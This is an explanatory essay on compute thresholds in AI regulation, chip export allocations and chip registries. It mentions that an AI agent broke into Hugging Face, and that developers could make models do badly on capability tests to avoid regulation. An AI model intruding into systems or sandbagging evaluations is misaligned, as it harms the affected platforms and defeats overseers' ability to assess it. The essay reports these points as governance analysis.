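The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, the total includes the compute used for every activity meant to improve the model before release. These activities include pre-training (the long first stage, usually on a huge body of text), fine-tuning on narrower data, and generating synthetic training data.

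Two American states set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, SB 53's total includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model.

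Whether a law applies can depend on which compute it counts. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 2.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic text. Public estimates usually count only the final pre-training run, so they would put this model at 7 × 10^25. The stages that California names add up to 9.5 × 10^25, just under its threshold of 10^26. Including the synthetic text, as the EU does, brings the total to 1.15 × 10^26. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so lawyers could argue about whether it counts.

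A rule based on compute also has to specify who is responsible for the total. In California, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's model wouldn't qualify, even if the combined total is far above that threshold. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one once somebody had used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune it. Under either approach, ten companies could each improve the same model slightly without any of them taking on a frontier developer's duties.

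CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that American bills often copy the high threshold of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and add a cost or revenue test. California places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The executive order also set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a model can be dangerous in biology with far less compute than a general-purpose chatbot needs.

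These thresholds determine which developers must do extra work, but none of them forbids a training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP.

### The same ability for fewer FLOP

The compute needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve, whereas a critical mass stays fixed. Estimates of the rate vary. Research cited in the law article found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. Scher and colleagues used a factor of three a year, and Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about six.

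The table applies each rate to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column uses the 2 × 10^23 FLOP that 16 H100s can do in a year at 40 percent utilisation.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |

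The last column is probably too pessimistic. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his example, with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Someone with a small cluster therefore can't expect all the gains that a leading company measures on its runs.

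On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

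Within a day, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic had confirmed the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training. The user thought this was bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute, since small unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Another user replied that the statement covers most of the models, not all, so the strongest may have used more.

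The worry about unmonitored clusters seems premature. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation takes about 29,000 H100s, and Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centres a third of that size fairly easily. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2,900, which is closer to the sizes they are unsure intelligence services would find.

California law doesn't count a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above that threshold, but a rival that never does would not be. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it may still cover most of the Claude models.

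### Which way to move the line

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP has become a political dispute in Washington. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 used the lower figure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he argued that the threshold would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. He said the leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

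Kaplan's statement weakens that comparison. If some models at the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations, they exceed the proposed line by less than a factor of ten. But Sacks has a point about the trend. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the cost falls as chips improve. The law article counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it was written.

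A fixed compute threshold therefore goes out of date as cheaper chips bring more ordinary developers above it and better algorithms let strong models stay below it. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary developers but miss more strong models, and lowering it would do the reverse. A revenue test like California's avoids part of this problem, because lawmakers can lower the compute threshold without burdening start-ups. But the revenue test does not address small companies that train dangerous models.

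The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold and add other indicators, such as benchmark results. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must prefer definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. These requirements favour compute over tests of ability, which developers can run only once a model exists.

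Some researchers have proposed adjusting FLOP counts for algorithmic efficiency instead of changing the threshold, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set a limit of 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the limit in 2026 would be 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 actual FLOP. But there is no agreed way to measure efficiency, and if the improvement were sixfold a year, the limit would be about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

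Another approach is to measure the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error after the first stage of training. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This is like measuring the enrichment of uranium instead of the separative work used to produce it, so better algorithms wouldn't loosen the limit.

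Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

### Compute spent running a model

A training threshold also leaves out the compute used for inference. One answer takes very little, but popular models produce many. Each token takes about a third as much compute in inference as in training, so inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens, which 100 million users at 10,000 tokens each per day would reach in 44 days.

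Running more copies of a model lets its owner do more of whatever the model can do, for example in a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign. Extra inference can also improve a single model's answers, because a user can have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result, or reason at length before it answers. According to the law article, many improvements made after pre-training are equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. At the fivefold figure, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, while its official training compute would hardly change.

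The EU and California count the inference used in reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts the inference used to generate synthetic data. Once the model is on sale, neither counts any more compute unless the developer trains the model further.

### Why keep a training threshold at all

The best defence of the threshold is that it only has to select models for closer inspection. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using it as a filter, followed by tests of what the model can do. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards against billing records for chip-hours. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out nearly all universities and small companies.

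Tests of a model's abilities relate more directly to danger than compute does, but they make a poor filter. There is no standard method, and different evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer could also avoid regulation by training a model to do badly on the tests. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but it is very hard to prove that it has none. Testing also takes time and money, so requiring it of every developer would burden many whose models pose no serious risk.

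A compute threshold can err in both directions. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, while a dangerous model below it gets no required scrutiny. Specialised models are the clearest case of the second error. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons agents. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took a tiny fraction of the compute used for leading language models.

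By Kaplan's figures, the models that the threshold wrongly misses now include general-purpose models at the frontier, which makes these errors more serious. The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its abilities match those of models above the line. The argument for a low line is stronger if crossing it only triggers a test than if it brings heavy duties.

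Developers might also split up their work or move it abroad to stay under a threshold, and there is still no industry standard for measuring and reporting training compute. These problems matter more when a threshold bans runs than when it only selects them for further scrutiny. A developer who understates a run by 20 percent to avoid paperwork does limited harm, but the same understatement could hide a forbidden run.

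California may soon rely less on its compute threshold. On November 18, 2026, the governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The state's choice of which companies to cover also affects other states, because New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report.

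Even a well-placed compute threshold determines only whose models the law covers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's separate threshold for mandatory reporting.

### Adding up a country's chips

A limit on a country's total chips would cover both training and inference. The United States came close to imposing one in January 2025 with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes how the rule would have worked.

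The framework put countries into three groups. Close allies could import advanced chips freely, and countries under an arms embargo, including China, would normally get none. Every other country had an allocation of about 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Officials would add up the TPP of the controlled chips going to each country. The Bureau would normally approve licences until the total reached the allocation, and then refuse them.

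At 40 percent utilisation, 50,000 H100s would take about ten months to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. A country that used its whole allocation on one project could therefore have matched a frontier run of 2025.

Three other routes lay outside the allocation:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these didn't count toward the country's total.
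- **National operators.** Approved companies based outside the embargoed countries could build data centres up to a set size in each country, under a separate allowance.
- **Global operators.** Approved companies from the United States and certain allies could build almost anywhere, but had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in those countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half in the United States.

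The exemption for small orders was a serious gap. Unlike the IAEA's exemption for small amounts of nuclear material, it had no cap on each country's total, so thirty buyers in one country, each importing the maximum, would have brought in 51,000 H100-equivalents in a year and doubled the country's allocation. A single buyer's 1,700 chips could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, twice the EU's threshold.

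The total also excluded weaker chips that weren't under export control, chips that a country made itself, and chips that its companies rented abroad. Nuclear safeguards count weak material at a lower weight, while the framework counted every controlled chip in full and left out chips just below the limits.

The framework also restricted exports of a model's unpublished weights if training it took 10^26 operations or more. A model above this threshold was exempt if it was less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download, so the effective threshold would have risen as downloadable models improved. Restricting such a model would have achieved little, since anyone could already get a better one.

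On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and that it damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These economic and diplomatic objections don't settle whether adding up chips by country can work. Limiting how much computing power each friendly country can have is much harder to defend diplomatically than limiting the performance of a single chip.

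No new set of country totals has replaced the allocations. The Bureau now mostly decides licence by licence, and the January 2026 cap on exports to China limits sales of each chip model separately.

Each country's chip allocation would have had to shrink as algorithms improved. Refusing new licences can hold a country's total steady, but reducing it requires persuading owners to give up chips. Iran put thousands of centrifuges in storage under the 2015 nuclear agreement in return for relief from sanctions. Friendly countries with paying customers for their chips would probably want much more in return for giving them up.

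### Counting every chip

To enforce a national total, officials must know how many chips a country has. Export records show how many were shipped in, but chips also break down, change owners and cross borders. A registry would need the main parts of nuclear accounting: an opening inventory, a common unit, a report of every transfer, and regular inspections that compare the records with what is there.

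In some ways chips are easier to account for than uranium. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, like the fuel assemblies at a reactor, and they don't stick to the inside of pipes as uranium can. If a company starts the year with 100,000 chips, buys 20,000 and scraps 5,000, it should have 115,000. If it can find only 114,000, measurement error can't explain the gap, so the other 1,000 were lost or stolen, or the records are wrong. A thousand H100s could do about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

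Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips on a list are missing, a random check of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Detecting 16 missing chips with the same confidence would require checking about 17,000. Because the number of checks depends on how small a loss matters, a registry would need its own significant quantity. If the concern is a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, that quantity is about 8,000 H100s. It would fall every year as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA has kept its significant quantity for uranium-235 at 25 kg since the 1970s.

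The hardest part of setting up a chip registry would be the initial count. Nvidia makes roughly six million AI chips a year, and a registry that recorded chips only as they left the factory would miss the millions already sold, some of them smuggled. Governments would have to require owners to declare these chips, and then look for undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with material that countries had produced before accepting inspections. But they deal mostly with governments and a limited number of licensed plants, whereas chips belong to thousands of private companies, universities and hospitals. Officials would also need rules for reporting resales, confirming where a chip is and certifying that a broken one is beyond repair.

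The registry would also need a common unit. TPP would work for training runs that depend on arithmetic, but it understates how well chips like the H20 run models. Recording both speed and memory for each chip would let officials recalculate the totals later if either measure turned out to matter more. Exempting chips below a threshold would spare gamers from registering, but without a cap on how many exempt chips one owner may hold, it would allow the same workaround as the framework's exemption for small orders.

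Counting chips shows officials where computing power is, but they need other records to learn how it is used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips, recording the chip type, GPU-hours and purpose, such as research or serving customers. Auditors would check the logs, and the public would see how each company divides its compute. In one illustration, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66 percent of its compute to make its models more capable, while one that is slowing down uses 20 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute, with outside evaluators verifying the figures.

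This accounting would include the many small experiments companies use to find better algorithms, which no training threshold adds up. Dean and Larsen think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. That is accurate enough to tell 66 percent from 20 percent.

A method with a 6 percent error wouldn't be accurate enough to find one forbidden run at a very large company. If the error applied to all the compute of a company with a million H100-equivalents, it would amount to 60,000 of them. At 40 percent utilisation, those could do about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than it took to train Grok 4. Nuclear accounting has the same problem at the largest plants.
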